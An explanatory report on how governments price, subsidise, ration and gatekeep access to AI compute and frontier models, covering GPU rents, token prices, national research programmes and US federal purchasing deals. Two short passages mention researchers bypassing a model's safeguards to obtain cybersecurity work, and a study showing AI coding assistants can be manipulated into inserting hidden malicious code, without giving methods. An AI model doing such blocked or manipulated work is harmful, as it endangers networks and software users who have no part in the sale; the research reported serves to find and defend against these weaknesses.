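# How governments price and allocate access to frontier AI compute and models

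## What governments price and what they ration

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable available at the time. Training and running one takes compute, meaning both chips and computing time on them. Private companies make and sell most frontier models and most of the compute behind them, but governments greatly influence who gets either and on what terms. Governments run public supercomputers, pay part of some users' cloud bills, buy model access for their own staff, and license or forbid sales.

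Terms of access vary widely even within one country, from a token price to an outright ban. In 2025 a US federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for $1. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, to block all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 model. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone until July 1.

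### What suppliers sell, and at what price

The most basic product on sale is the chip. AI work runs mainly on GPUs (graphics processing units), and Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, is still the usual reference chip for prices. Buyers own the hardware and pay to power and house it, and it loses value as newer chips arrive. In its market note *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, the Chinese price reporter SMM cited a seller's quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 machine. That equals 40 months' rent at 85,000 yuan a month, the highest rent for the same machine in the Yangtze River Delta. SMM cautions that one quote doesn't represent the market.

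Most users rent chips by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. They can rent on demand, accept interruptible service, reserve a block of time in advance, or sign a contract for months or years. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges up front for reserved blocks and adjusts its prices as supply and demand shift. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the H100 at $5.19 an hour in US regions and $4.72 in London or Tokyo. A worked example from AWS for March 2025 implies a price of $3.93 in Ohio, about a quarter less than the later US price.

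The data firm Silicon Data compiles a daily index of H100 rents, which stood at $3.10 per GPU-hour in late November 2026, according to the firm's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. Amazon's $5.19 is higher partly because the two prices are from different dates and partly because Amazon is selling a reservation. S&P Global Energy, which announced its own daily GPU prices in late 2026, says prices are hard to compare because they differ by chip generation, provider, type of service and contract. It is an open question whether compute is uniform enough to trade like a metal. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that two large exchange operators, CME and ICE, were still waiting in November 2026 for US regulators to approve futures contracts on GPU rents.

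Many customers pay to use a model on someone else's servers instead of renting chips. They pay by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Developers charge separately for input, the text a customer sends, and output, the text the model generates. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's own example, an hour of coding with the slightly more expensive Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs about 71 cents, including 8 cents for running time. Customers who can wait for their results pay half the token price, and those who want all processing kept in the United States pay 10% more. Large customers negotiate their prices.

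The market average is far lower. Silicon Data put it at $0.65 per million tokens on November 21, 2026, down from $0.79 a week earlier. That figure blends input and output prices across more than 300 models and gives the most weight to the most-used models, many of which are cheap. It can fall because users move to cheaper models, even if no seller cuts a price. The average is a fair benchmark for AI use in general, but the developer's list price is a better comparison for access to a frontier model.

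Early access to an unreleased model is the exception because it usually has no posted price. The developer picks a few organisations to use the model first, often to test it or to prepare defences against what it can do. Who makes the selection matters a great deal, because selection rather than price determines who gets access.

The market value of these units changes over time. By October 2026, the rent of an H100 had risen 35% since January and that of its successor, the H200, 160%, according to data from the firm Ornn reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Token prices have fallen over a longer period. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between late 2021 and late 2024. If a government had promised researchers a fixed number of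 H100-hours in January 2026, the grant would have been worth about a third more by the autumn, whereas a fixed number of tokens at a given level of capability, promised in 2021, would have lost nearly all its market value in three years.

### Four roles of the state

As a provider, the state owns or funds the machines and allocates time on them, as the British government does with Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. As a subsidiser, it leaves supply to private firms and pays part of the user's bill, as India does when start-ups and researchers rent GPUs from approved cloud companies. As a buyer, it purchases model access for officials. The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates government-wide software deals through its OneGov programme. In November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* listed Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency until February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, GSA's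 current term for AI.) As a gatekeeper, the state decides whether a sale goes ahead, even if it neither supplies nor pays for anything. The Commerce Department did this with Fable 5.

Different parties bear the cost of the low prices in these arrangements. When a state provides or subsidises compute, taxpayers cover the difference between the cost and the access price, which is what the user pays for a unit of compute or model use after any subsidy or discount. In the OneGov deals, the seller gives up the revenue, presumably because it expects something in return later. The two kinds of arrangement can look identical to the user, but different parties have the power to end them.

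One government can also have several roles in dealing with the same company. The Atlantic Council notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 while the Commerce Department kept a testing agreement with the company. In November, GSA still listed Anthropic's Claude for agencies at 40% off the token price.

### Why a low price forces rationing

The market price is the price at which buyers want as much as sellers offer. Suppose a public computing centre has 1,000 H100-hours a day, and users would request exactly that many at $3.10 an hour. If the centre charges $1, people who wouldn't pay $3.10 will also apply, and requests might rise to 2,500 hours. Somebody then has to turn down requests for 1,500 hours, using a committee that ranks proposals, a queue, a cap on each user, a lottery or a rule about who may apply. Rationing means deciding who gets access by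 rule, committee or official choice instead of by price.

A government can put off the choice by renting more capacity. In the example, it would pay $2.10 on top of each user's dollar, or $5,250 a day to meet all 2,500 requests. But its budget is also limited, and in a tight market its purchases raise the rent for everyone else. A less visible option is to restrict who is eligible. Google can offer Gemini for $0.47 an agency partly because only federal agencies qualify, which caps the number of buyers whatever the price.

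Real discounts are harder to interpret than the example suggests. SMM reports that a university in north-western China charges its users 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, a cheaper Nvidia card, which is about 38% less than the 1.92 yuan a commercial platform charges. SMM attributes the difference to cost structures as well as subsidy, and advises against comparing the two prices directly. Working out how much of the 38% is subsidy would require knowing the university's costs.

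Private sellers, like governments, sometimes ration access instead of leaving allocation to price. The price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, shows on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so a customer without a contract could be willing to pay the going rate and still get none. The firm's composite price stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 over the first three months of the year, while contract rents rose from a range of $1.50–2.05 in January to $2.10–2.70 in April. Newcomer describes start-ups struggling against industry giants for compute. Model developers also ration access. Anthropic limits how much each customer can send, with higher limits for higher usage tiers.

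Gatekeeping is a purer form of rationing because it doesn't depend on a low price. Foreign customers of Fable 5 were paying Anthropic's normal rates when the Commerce Department cut off their access. The department did so because of a security risk, which paying more would not have removed.

### Races, and people outside the deal

Much of this activity has the same justification, a competitive race. In such a race, each party's reward depends on being ahead of the others, so each has reason to move faster or spend more than it would alone. Firms race for customers, revenue and capital. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the run on GPUs in early 2026 partly to money that Anthropic, OpenAI and newer laboratories had raised. States race for military strength, industry, and the influence they gain when other countries depend on their technology.

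The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", and GSA presents the OneGov deals as support for that plan. Competition between American developers is less closely linked to competition with China than this implies. A low price for federal agencies clearly helps one American developer against another, and the prices on GSA's list look like the product of such a contest, with xAI's Grok at $0.42 an agency, Perplexity at $0.25 and Gemini at $0.47. The deals help the United States against China only if officials' use of these tools makes the government, or the companies behind the tools, stronger than they would otherwise have been, which may be so but can't be established from the low prices.

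A race also gives each competitor a reason to disregard harm to others. An external harm is a loss to people who neither sold nor bought the access, and an external benefit is a gain to such people. Electricity is one example of external harm. Litowitz and his co-authors argue that AI companies in the United States buy power at regulated industrial rates, about 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that are below the full cost to society of generating it, leaving other ratepayers and the environment to bear the rest. At the high end of projections for 2028, the AI industry would use 326 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $23 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Any gap between the rate and the full cost would apply to every kilowatt-hour.

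The harm at issue with Fable 5 came from using the model. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed its safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work that the safeguards should have blocked. If a customer uses such a model to attack a hospital's network, the hospital has no part in the sale and no say in its price. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same work and that defenders did it routinely. Such defensive work has an external benefit, since a defender who finds and repairs a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who runs it. The same capability, at the same token price, can therefore harm or help strangers, depending on who uses it.

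Rationing, unlike a uniform price, can separate attackers from defenders, provided that whoever decides on access can tell them apart. An order that shuts out every foreign national, including those who work at Anthropic, is a very crude way to separate them.

Each of these arrangements raises two questions. The first is whether recipients come to expect the access to last, so that an agency paying 47 cents or a laboratory with free GPU-hours plans around a price that someone else can withdraw. The second is whether the price leaves out risk by falling below the cost of provision plus the expected external harm, minus the external benefit.

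## Public computing time: price lists, vouchers and free grants

Many governments offer researchers and start-ups computing time below the market price. India and Singapore publish a price for each type of chip. The United States, Canada, Britain and the EU give free time to applicants who pass a review, and some Chinese cities pay part of a firm's bill from a private supplier.

### India's subsidised price list

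In August 2024 the IndiaAI Mission, India's national AI programme, invited private cloud and data-centre firms to supply GPUs to approved users. Nineteen firms applied, and in January 2025 the Mission opened the price offers of the ten that had passed a technical evaluation (IndiaAI, 2025). The lowest offers set the rates. Suppliers offered 14,517 GPUs at those rates, which averaged ₹115 an hour, according to a government answer in the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). The state pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill.

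IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) lists a machine with eight H100s at ₹1,224 an hour, or ₹153 per chip, as of March 13, 2026. This is almost certainly the price before the subsidy, because IndiaAI asks applicants to draft a bill from its rate list and request a subsidy with it. A user who gets the full 40% subsidy would then pay about ₹92 per chip an hour.

Ministers usually quote a lower figure. In March 2026, one told parliament that users pay around ₹65 per GPU-hour (New Kerala, *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, 2026). That looks like an average across all chip types after the subsidy, since 60% of ₹115 is ₹69, and it understates what an H100 costs.

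Suppliers' bids set the listed prices, which don't always rise with performance. Eight of the older 40-gigabyte A100 chips cost ₹3,175.66 an hour, while eight 80-gigabyte A100s cost ₹1,087.20. A single H200 costs ₹140, less than the older H100, but two H200s cost ₹510. Presumably different suppliers made the lowest offer for each configuration, and some configurations drew little competition. Users who can adapt their work to whichever machine is cheapest pay much less.

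Much of the discount comes from suppliers' low bids. When the government presented the scheme, the IT minister said the world price was $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, or up to ₹259, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. He said the bid price for high-end chips was about ₹150, which is close to the list price of an H100 a year later. Measured against his world price, the low bids account for between half and two-thirds of an H100 user's total saving, and the subsidy accounts for the rest. It is unclear why suppliers bid so low, but they may have valued steady, state-backed demand or had spare chips.

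Recognised start-ups, small firms, researchers, students and public bodies may apply. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a critique by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, reports that start-ups must show experience in AI and that researchers need an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, or an equivalent record. Requests below 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic approval. A government committee decides on larger requests each month, and approval lapses if the applicant does not start within 30 days.

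Companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, get better terms. A person familiar with the policy says in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* that the state pays all of their computing costs. The Press Information Bureau (2026), the government's press office, reports that the first two rounds drew more than 500 proposals for this support and that 12 start-ups were selected.

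Elsewhere in the programme, supply seems to exceed use. The Takshashila Institution found just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use in February 2026, about 40% of the 38,000 then on offer, and suggested that paperwork may be holding applicants back. The other GPUs may not have been idle, since they belong to private firms that can presumably rent them to other customers. The state pays nothing for hours that its users don't take. By March the government had approved 190 projects, including 78 from government bodies and 46 from start-ups and small firms.

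An Indian user pays the supplier directly, and the state covers its share. If the subsidy ends, the user can probably stay on the same machine, but the H100 price rises by two-thirds, from ₹92 to ₹153.

### Singapore's prices by class of user

Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre charges researchers according to who funds the project and whether they share their data. Its *Strategic Resource Allocation Policy, Pricing & FAQ* (2026) sets the price of an H100-hour from July 2026 at S$0.98 for projects funded by the national research plan, RIE, or run under the quotas of universities and other institutions. Other projects pay S$1.23 if they share their data and S$1.84 if they don't.

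The extra S$0.61 is in effect a charge for not sharing data that would benefit others. The centre says it keeps the standard rate lower to encourage sharing.

Even though it charges for time, the centre has more applicants than it can serve, so it also rations. It reserves 60% of H100 time for RIE projects, 20% for institutions, 10% for projects with other funding and 2.5% for small firms and start-ups. The rest goes to training and supercomputing research. A national committee selects RIE projects based on national priority, whether the work can use a lot of hardware efficiently, and how well the applicant used earlier grants. There are two application rounds a year when capacity allows. Successful applicants get all the hours they requested for the whole project, and unsuccessful ones have to look to commercial clouds.

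Applicants must budget for the computing at commercial cloud rates, so that the research can go ahead if the centre turns them down. This probably does more than a warning would to stop a laboratory from depending on the low price, because the grant already includes money for an alternative.

Since the latest revision of the policy, approved users pay each quarter for the hours they forecast or the hours they use, whichever is greater. A project that forecasts 1,500 hours and uses 1,000 pays for 1,500. Users can change a forecast with a month's notice. If a project uses less than half its forecast over six months, the centre may take back the rest of its hours. A project that outlasts its grant must apply for renewal, which depends on spare capacity and the committee's approval.

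### Canada's competition and the US research resource

Canada publishes unusually full figures on how much computing time researchers request and receive. Its national research computing service is free to academic researchers, but large users compete each year for a guaranteed share. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) measures GPU time in reference GPU units (RGUs), with faster chips counting as more units. One RGU-year is the use of one unit for a year.

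| Year | GPU capacity (RGU-years) | Requested | Granted | Granted as share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6,164 | 23,990 | 5,022 | 21% |
| 2025 | 19,475 | 43,862 | 13,673 | 31% |

In a year, Canada more than tripled its capacity of GPUs, the chips that AI needs, but it still met less than a third of requests for them because requests nearly doubled. By contrast, it met 84% of requests for ordinary processors (CPUs), which are used mainly in older kinds of scientific computing.

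But the 31% overstates the unmet need. The Alliance warns that applicants struggle to estimate their GPU needs and in most cases ask for more than they use. Applicants who expect their requests to be cut also have a reason to ask for too much. At the Alliance's estimate of full cost, C$1,167 per RGU-year, the 2025 GPU grants were worth about C$16 million and the requests about C$51 million, but applicants didn't have to pay anything towards what they requested. Requests under Singapore's rules are better evidence of need because they cost applicants money.

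More than 100 academic experts score the Canadian applications, and technical staff check whether each request is reasonable. The Alliance then scales grants according to the score, the team's size and its past use, among other things. It makes many partial grants because one of its principles is that all applicants should share the burden of the shortage, whereas Singapore funds fewer projects in full. Partial grants suit work that a researcher can slow down or shrink, but they are much less useful for training a model that needs a minimum amount of compute to work at all.

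Researchers who are refused a grant, or whose grant ends, can still use the system, because anyone with an account can run jobs on spare capacity at lower priority and without a guarantee. The 2025 grants took up 70% of GPU capacity, which left room for these jobs. Holders of some multi-year awards go through only the technical check, so an established project has a better idea of its prospects than a new one.

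The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), began as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on publicly funded machines with gifts from companies, and users pay nothing for the time. According to NSF, one of the companies, Voltage Park, pledged a million H100-hours. That would be worth $3.1 million at the late-November 2026 index price.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the pilot's terms as of January 2026. The project must have an AI component, the team must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, and the results must be openly available. Most resources don't require US citizenship. Proposals run to three pages, at least two reviewers read each one, and a committee matches the chosen projects with machines. Every provider, including the companies, has a representative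 on that committee, but applicants who want only government machines can ask to be hidden from the companies. Grants last up to 12 months. Beginners can apply for a smaller grant of up to three months and get a decision within two weeks.

NAIRR publishes project counts more readily than hours. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, from April 2025, senior NSF official Antypas (2025) counted more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. Some requests may still have been under review, and the counts don't show how much the committee cut the time of approved projects. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explicitly allows such cuts. If a good proposal needs more time than its chosen machine has free, the project moves to other machines that can meet the need as far as possible. NAIRR could therefore have approved 58% of requests but a much smaller share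 of the hours requested.

The companies' contributions have also proved less permanent than the public machines. By January 2026 the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause", while Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still providing cloud time. A researcher who had built software around one of the paused services would have to move it. NAIRR was due to expire that month, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF decided to make it permanent. In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will lead it. The centre will provide coordination, training and support, but its funding doesn't guarantee that companies will renew their contributions or that any project will get a second year.

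### Britain and the EU

Britain spreads its grants across many machines. *Access to High Performance Computing* (2025), from the national research funder UKRI, lists the time available on each machine in the autumn 2025 round. JADE 2.5, a small system with 24 AMD chips, had 42,000 GPU-hours available over six months and a minimum request of 4,000, so it could support at most ten projects. Baskerville, which runs mainly on A100s, had 175,000 GPU-hours available per quarter. Earlier awards ranged from 5,000 to 100,000 hours per quarter, so one large project could take more than half of the total.

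Allocations last only three months on Baskerville and six on JADE, and sometimes a machine closes while researchers still need it. Projects on another system, Sulis, had to finish by the end of March 2026 because its future after that was uncertain. ARCHER2, the national flagship, was scheduled to close in November 2026, but its replacement in Edinburgh isn't due until 2027.

The government has a separate programme for AI, the AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI and gives approved users free time. The EU's equivalent is a network of AI Factories, supercomputing centres with support staff for AI users. They belong to EuroHPC, through which the EU and its member states jointly buy and run supercomputers, and they offer free time to European start-ups and small firms as well as researchers.

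*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Britain allocates public computing time in practice. It is based on interviews with people from seven organisations, including the department responsible for the AI Research Resource, and reports that human review, more than hardware, limits how many projects the system can handle. A single allocation review can take 60 to 100 person-hours. Decisions arrive months after the call opens, which is a long wait for a three-month grant, particularly when models and chips change every few months.

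Zachariadis and colleagues also distinguish reserved time from productive time. Most facilities record ten hours of use for a job that holds a chip for ten hours but computes for only four. Users have good reason to reserve more time than they need, because many systems stop jobs that overrun. DiRAC, a service for physicists and astronomers, tries to limit the waste by letting credits expire each quarter and reviewing small users who fall below 50% use and large users who fall below 80%. None of the operators could say how much useful work their machines were doing, so high occupancy is weak evidence that a country needs more chips.

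Grant-holders still have to queue for their computing time, so scheduling software rations it a second time. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated a busy system with jobs modelled on those of Anvil, an American supercomputer that also serves NAIRR. The average wait was 113 minutes when jobs ran in order of arrival, and 81 minutes on the same machines when the scheduling rule accounted for job size. The choice of rule made almost no difference on Anvil's actual records from 2022 and 2023, when only about a quarter of its capacity was in use. Better scheduling can shorten waits on a crowded machine, but it can't do much for a country where most of the unmet demand comes from applicants who don't get past the review committee.

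### Vouchers

A compute voucher is a government's promise to pay part of a user's bill from a private supplier, usually up to a limit. India's 40% subsidy uses such vouchers, according to Outlook Business. Chinese cities, including Shanghai and Shenzhen, issue vouchers to local firms, so the price a start-up pays can depend on where it registers.

Suppose a city pays half of a firm's computing bill, up to a maximum subsidy of $100,000. A firm that rents 50,000 H100-hours at $3.10 owes $155,000 and pays $77,500 of it. A firm that rents 100,000 hours owes $310,000, receives the maximum subsidy and pays $210,000. After reaching the maximum, a firm pays the full $3.10 for every additional hour. Such a voucher therefore changes the decisions of small users much more than those of a large developer, unless the maximum is very high.

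A voucher gives users more choice than a grant of time on a state-owned machine, because they can pick their supplier and leave a bad one. Zachariadis and colleagues describe China's national research computing as centralised, with priority for strategic missions, so a voucher can also serve firms whose work wouldn't qualify there. The city issuing the voucher doesn't have to buy any chips. Vouchers work well when local data centres have idle chips, but when the centres are full, they may mostly raise rental prices for chips, and the subsidy then goes to the supplier.

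### What 100,000 H100-hours cost

A project that needs 100,000 H100-hours would keep about 140 chips busy for a month. The table below compares what that project would pay in each place. Indian prices are converted at ₹86 to the dollar, the rate implied by the minister's comparison, and Singapore prices at 78 US cents to the Singapore dollar. Small differences between places are not very meaningful, because the prices come from different months of 2026 and exchange rates move.

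| Source of the hours | Price per H100-hour | Cost of 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, reserved block in the US | $5.19 | $519,000 |
| Silicon Data's market index | $3.10 | $310,000 |
| India, list price | ₹153 ($1.78) | $178,000 |
| Singapore, other funding, no data sharing | S$1.84 ($1.44) | $144,000 |
| India, after a 40% subsidy | ₹92 ($1.07) | $107,000 |
| Singapore, other funding, with data sharing | S$1.23 ($0.96) | $96,000 |
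| Singapore, nationally funded project | S$0.98 ($0.76) | $76,000 |
| Free grant | $0 | $0 |

At Singapore's most favourable rate, users pay a quarter of the market index. Before any subsidy, India's list price is 57% of the index, partly because the index has risen since the suppliers bid.

The free grant is cheapest only if the project gets all the hours it requests. If the grant were cut to 31% of the request, the Canadian average, the project would receive 31,000 free hours and have to buy the other 69,000. At the index price those would cost $214,000, more than the entire project would cost on the Indian or Singapore price lists. JADE doesn't have 100,000 hours to give, and on Baskerville that amount would equal the largest earlier award for a quarter. In India a request of this size is 20 times the limit for automatic approval, so it would also need a committee's approval.

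The order changes for a small project. A student who needs 500 hours would pay $1,550 at the index price, but could get them free in Canada from spare capacity without writing a competitive application. Free programmes work best for this kind of user, for whom the main drawback is the time they take and the risk of a cut is small.

### Evidence of results

Most published results are counts of users. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, and by September 2026 NSF counted over 800 projects. The Indian government publishes numbers of chips, proposals and projects. These figures show that people want access, as expected at such low prices.

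Some of the individual projects NSF describes clearly help people outside the programme. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR time to show that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. NSF says many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without NAIRR. This is plausible for small universities, but NSF doesn't compare its users with similar researchers who didn't get NAIRR time.

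The best-known estimates of value concern older scientific computing. Zachariadis and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy London Economics for EPSRC, a British research funder, which found benefits of £6.50 to £19.50 for each pound spent on supercomputers over ten years. For the Met Office, Britain's weather service, the published ratio is 9 to 1. The methods differ, so the figures aren't comparable, and neither is a good guide to what a start-up achieves with subsidised H100s. Unlike most AI projects, a better weather forecast has millions of users from the first day.

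No published evaluation appears to isolate the effect of IndiaAI, NAIRR or the Canadian GPU grants on what recipients produce. In Canada, the Alliance gave CPU time in 2025 only to applications that scored at least 2.1 out of 5, so a researcher could compare teams just above and just below that line. But the average score was 3.9, so there may be too few teams near the cut-off to learn much. Comparing generously and harshly scaled GPU grants might work better. Both approaches would require operators to record what projects achieved with their time, and Zachariadis and colleagues found that British operators don't do so consistently.

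### How far the grants reach

These amounts are all small compared with a frontier training run. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took about 31 million H100-hours. The project in the worked example would supply a third of 1% of that, and Voltage Park's entire gift to NAIRR about 3%. Dahan and colleagues list 1,360 H100-class chips in NAIRR's public machines. Running continuously, all of them together would need more than two and a half years to do the same training, and only part of their time is available to NAIRR. NAIRR projects get 2.6 million A100-equivalent hours a year on Delta and DeltaAI, two of its main systems, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*.

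Training a leading model also takes more compute now than it did in 2024. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months, which amounts to 28-fold growth in two years. GPU-hours grow more slowly because newer chips do more in an hour, but a grant of fixed size still covers a shrinking fraction of the training for a leading model. The paper also reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

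India comes closest to funding a frontier-scale training run. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the total subsidy allocated at ₹13.26 billion, about $154 million. If all of it went to free H100 time, it would cover 87 million hours at the list price, almost three times what Llama 3.1 405B needed. But the money is spread over many projects. If the 12 selected start-ups shared all of it equally and nobody else got anything, each would have about 7 million hours, less than a quarter of the Llama run. That's enough to train a capable model for Indian languages. To match the current leaders, the programme would have to concentrate its resources on one or two companies, which it hasn't attempted.

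Most users of these programmes don't need to train a frontier model, though, and many can do useful work by studying or adapting a smaller one. Those who need frontier capability can often use someone else's model. In January 2026 NAIRR's list of private-sector resources included Anthropic and OpenAI, and its grants could be made in tokens or credits. A university team that could never afford to train such a model can use a three-page proposal to get access to one for testing. The developer sets the terms, and access lasts only as long as it keeps contributing.

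## Model access bought for officials and the public at token prices

Governments also buy access to finished models for their own staff. The largest such programme is GSA's OneGov. Its main AI offers cost an agency $1 or less for the first year. Since autumn 2026, agencies have paid for the ChatGPT and Claude tokens their staff use, at a discount from the list price.

### The first offers

In August 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, for $1 per agency. GSA encouraged other American developers to follow. That month, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 per agency, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47. In September, xAI undercut them by offering 18 months of Grok for $0.42. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offered its product for $0.25 in March 2026, according to Potomac Officers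 Club (2026), an events group for government contractors.

The fee covered more than a chatbot. Anthropic promised technical help and new models as it released them. Google included image and video generation, a search tool for an agency's own documents, and software for building AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. xAI assigned engineers to help agencies adopt Grok. GSA also described an "upgrade path" to more expensive xAI subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits.

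Access spread much faster than it would have through separate purchases. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders and that about 3.4 million people could use the tools, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). If every order had been for a $1 offer, the developers would have earned about $120 in total. By September GSA's figure had risen to 3.5 million employees, but that includes people who have access and don't use it. OpenAI reported just over 1 million government users of ChatGPT, including those in state and local governments.

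### From a flat fee to metered use

Smeltzer warned in August 2026 that prices would "eventually increase", and the prices of two of the five products soon rose. The table shows each product's first price and its terms on GSA's list of November 25, 2026.

| Developer | First price per agency | Terms in November 2026 | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
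| Google | $0.47 | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

OpenAI's new agreement took effect on October 1, runs for 27 months and requires no minimum purchase or platform fee. OpenAI also waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user a month, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports. It opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments, bringing the number of eligible people to about 23 million. Anthropic extended its old offer by a month and then moved to similar terms.

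Google has kept its flat price, but only through short extensions. The second one appeared on GSA's website two days after the offer had lapsed, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Even on the offer's last day, an agency that relied on Gemini had no public assurance of what it would pay the following week.

The move to metered billing greatly increases costs. Suppose an agency has 10,000 users, and each sends 2 million input tokens and receives 0.2 million output tokens a month. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 and $20 per million, each user costs $8 for input and $4 for output. The agency owes $120,000 a month, or $72,000 after a 40% discount. The discounted bill is $864,000 a year, compared with $1 under the old Claude offer. GSA originally announced that offer at $1 per agency, but press reports give the price as $1 per user. At $1 per user,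 the agency would have paid $10,000 a year, little more than 1% of the new bill.

The choice of model and the distribution of use within the agency each matter as much as the discount. If the same users all switched to Claude Fable 5.1, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, the discounted bill would rise to $180,000 a month. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* quotes Tracy Woo of the analyst firm Forrester as saying that a small group of power users can account for a disproportionate share of costs. If 500 of the 10,000 users consumed 20 times as much as the rest, the discounted Opus bill would rise from $72,000 to about $140,000. An agency could easily fail to budget for this, because 95% of its staff would be using exactly as much as planned.

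GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly. In ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, Sterling Thomas predicts that federal AI use will slow significantly over the next eight to ten months as trial prices end. Thomas is chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. He notes that private companies have already begun to cap their employees' daily tokens. He also mentions a cheaper option, which is to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an agency's own machines. But foreign developers make many of these models, which restricts their use in the federal government.

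A slowdown would not necessarily be a loss. When extra use is free, staff have no reason to avoid tasks for which the model is barely useful, and a bill gives managers a reason to identify them. But agencies may cut the wrong uses, because token counts don't measure a task's value. Justin Herman of the AI company Cognition instead recommends fixed-price contracts tied to results, arguing that contracts based only on consumption tend to increase it. His proposal would move the risk of a large bill to the supplier, which would presumably charge for taking it on.

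On their own, the new percentage discounts also don't protect agencies from list price increases, although GSA describes OpenAI's terms as "stable, discounted pricing". If a developer raised its list price by 20%, agencies would pay 20% more. Agencies will benefit, like other customers, if token prices keep falling.

### What GSA counts as a saving

In September 2026 GSA put OneGov's savings at about $1.68 billion since the programme began, including $1.4 billion from AI. By late October the AI figure was about $1.6 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. A GSA spokesperson explained in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026) that the agency calculates savings by subtracting the price paid from the commercial list price and multiplying the difference by the quantity bought. It then adds savings reported by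 vendors to fill gaps in its own purchase records.

GSA's formula measures the size of a discount, which equals the money saved only if the agency would otherwise have bought the same quantity at the list price. Suppose an agency with 10,000 employees pays $1 in total for a product with a list price of $15 per user a month. Applied to every employee, the formula gives a saving of $1.8 million a year. If the agency would otherwise have bought licences for 1,000 people, it would have spent $180,000, so it saved only that amount, and the other $1.62 million is the list price of licences it would not have bought.

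The AI savings reported in September work out at $400 for each employee with access. That access could be worth far more than $400 for an employee who uses the model to clear a backlog of benefit claims, but it has no value for one who never logs in. Estimating its value would mean measuring changes in the work, such as the time officials spend on a claim or the number of errors they make. Small time savings may be enough to cover the price. In the earlier example of metered use, each user costs $7.20 a month after the discount. If an hour of an official's time costs $60, the model pays for itself by saving about seven minutes a month, provided the official puts those minutes to use and doesn't spend them correcting the model's output.

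The formula can show a large saving while spending rises. Anthropic estimates that its new agreement could save the government $1 billion. If that figure comes entirely from the 40% discount, agencies would have to use $2.5 billion worth of tokens at list prices and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion, compared with almost nothing under the previous offer.

The purchase records may also be unreliable. In August 2026, GSA's inspector general published *The Processes FAS Uses to Ensure It Awards and Collects Accurate Product Data Are Ineffective*, an audit of FAS, the part of GSA that runs its purchasing programmes. Earlier audits had found errors in the transaction data, including wrong part numbers, which can match a purchase to the wrong list price. Such errors probably matter less here than the choice of list price as the baseline.

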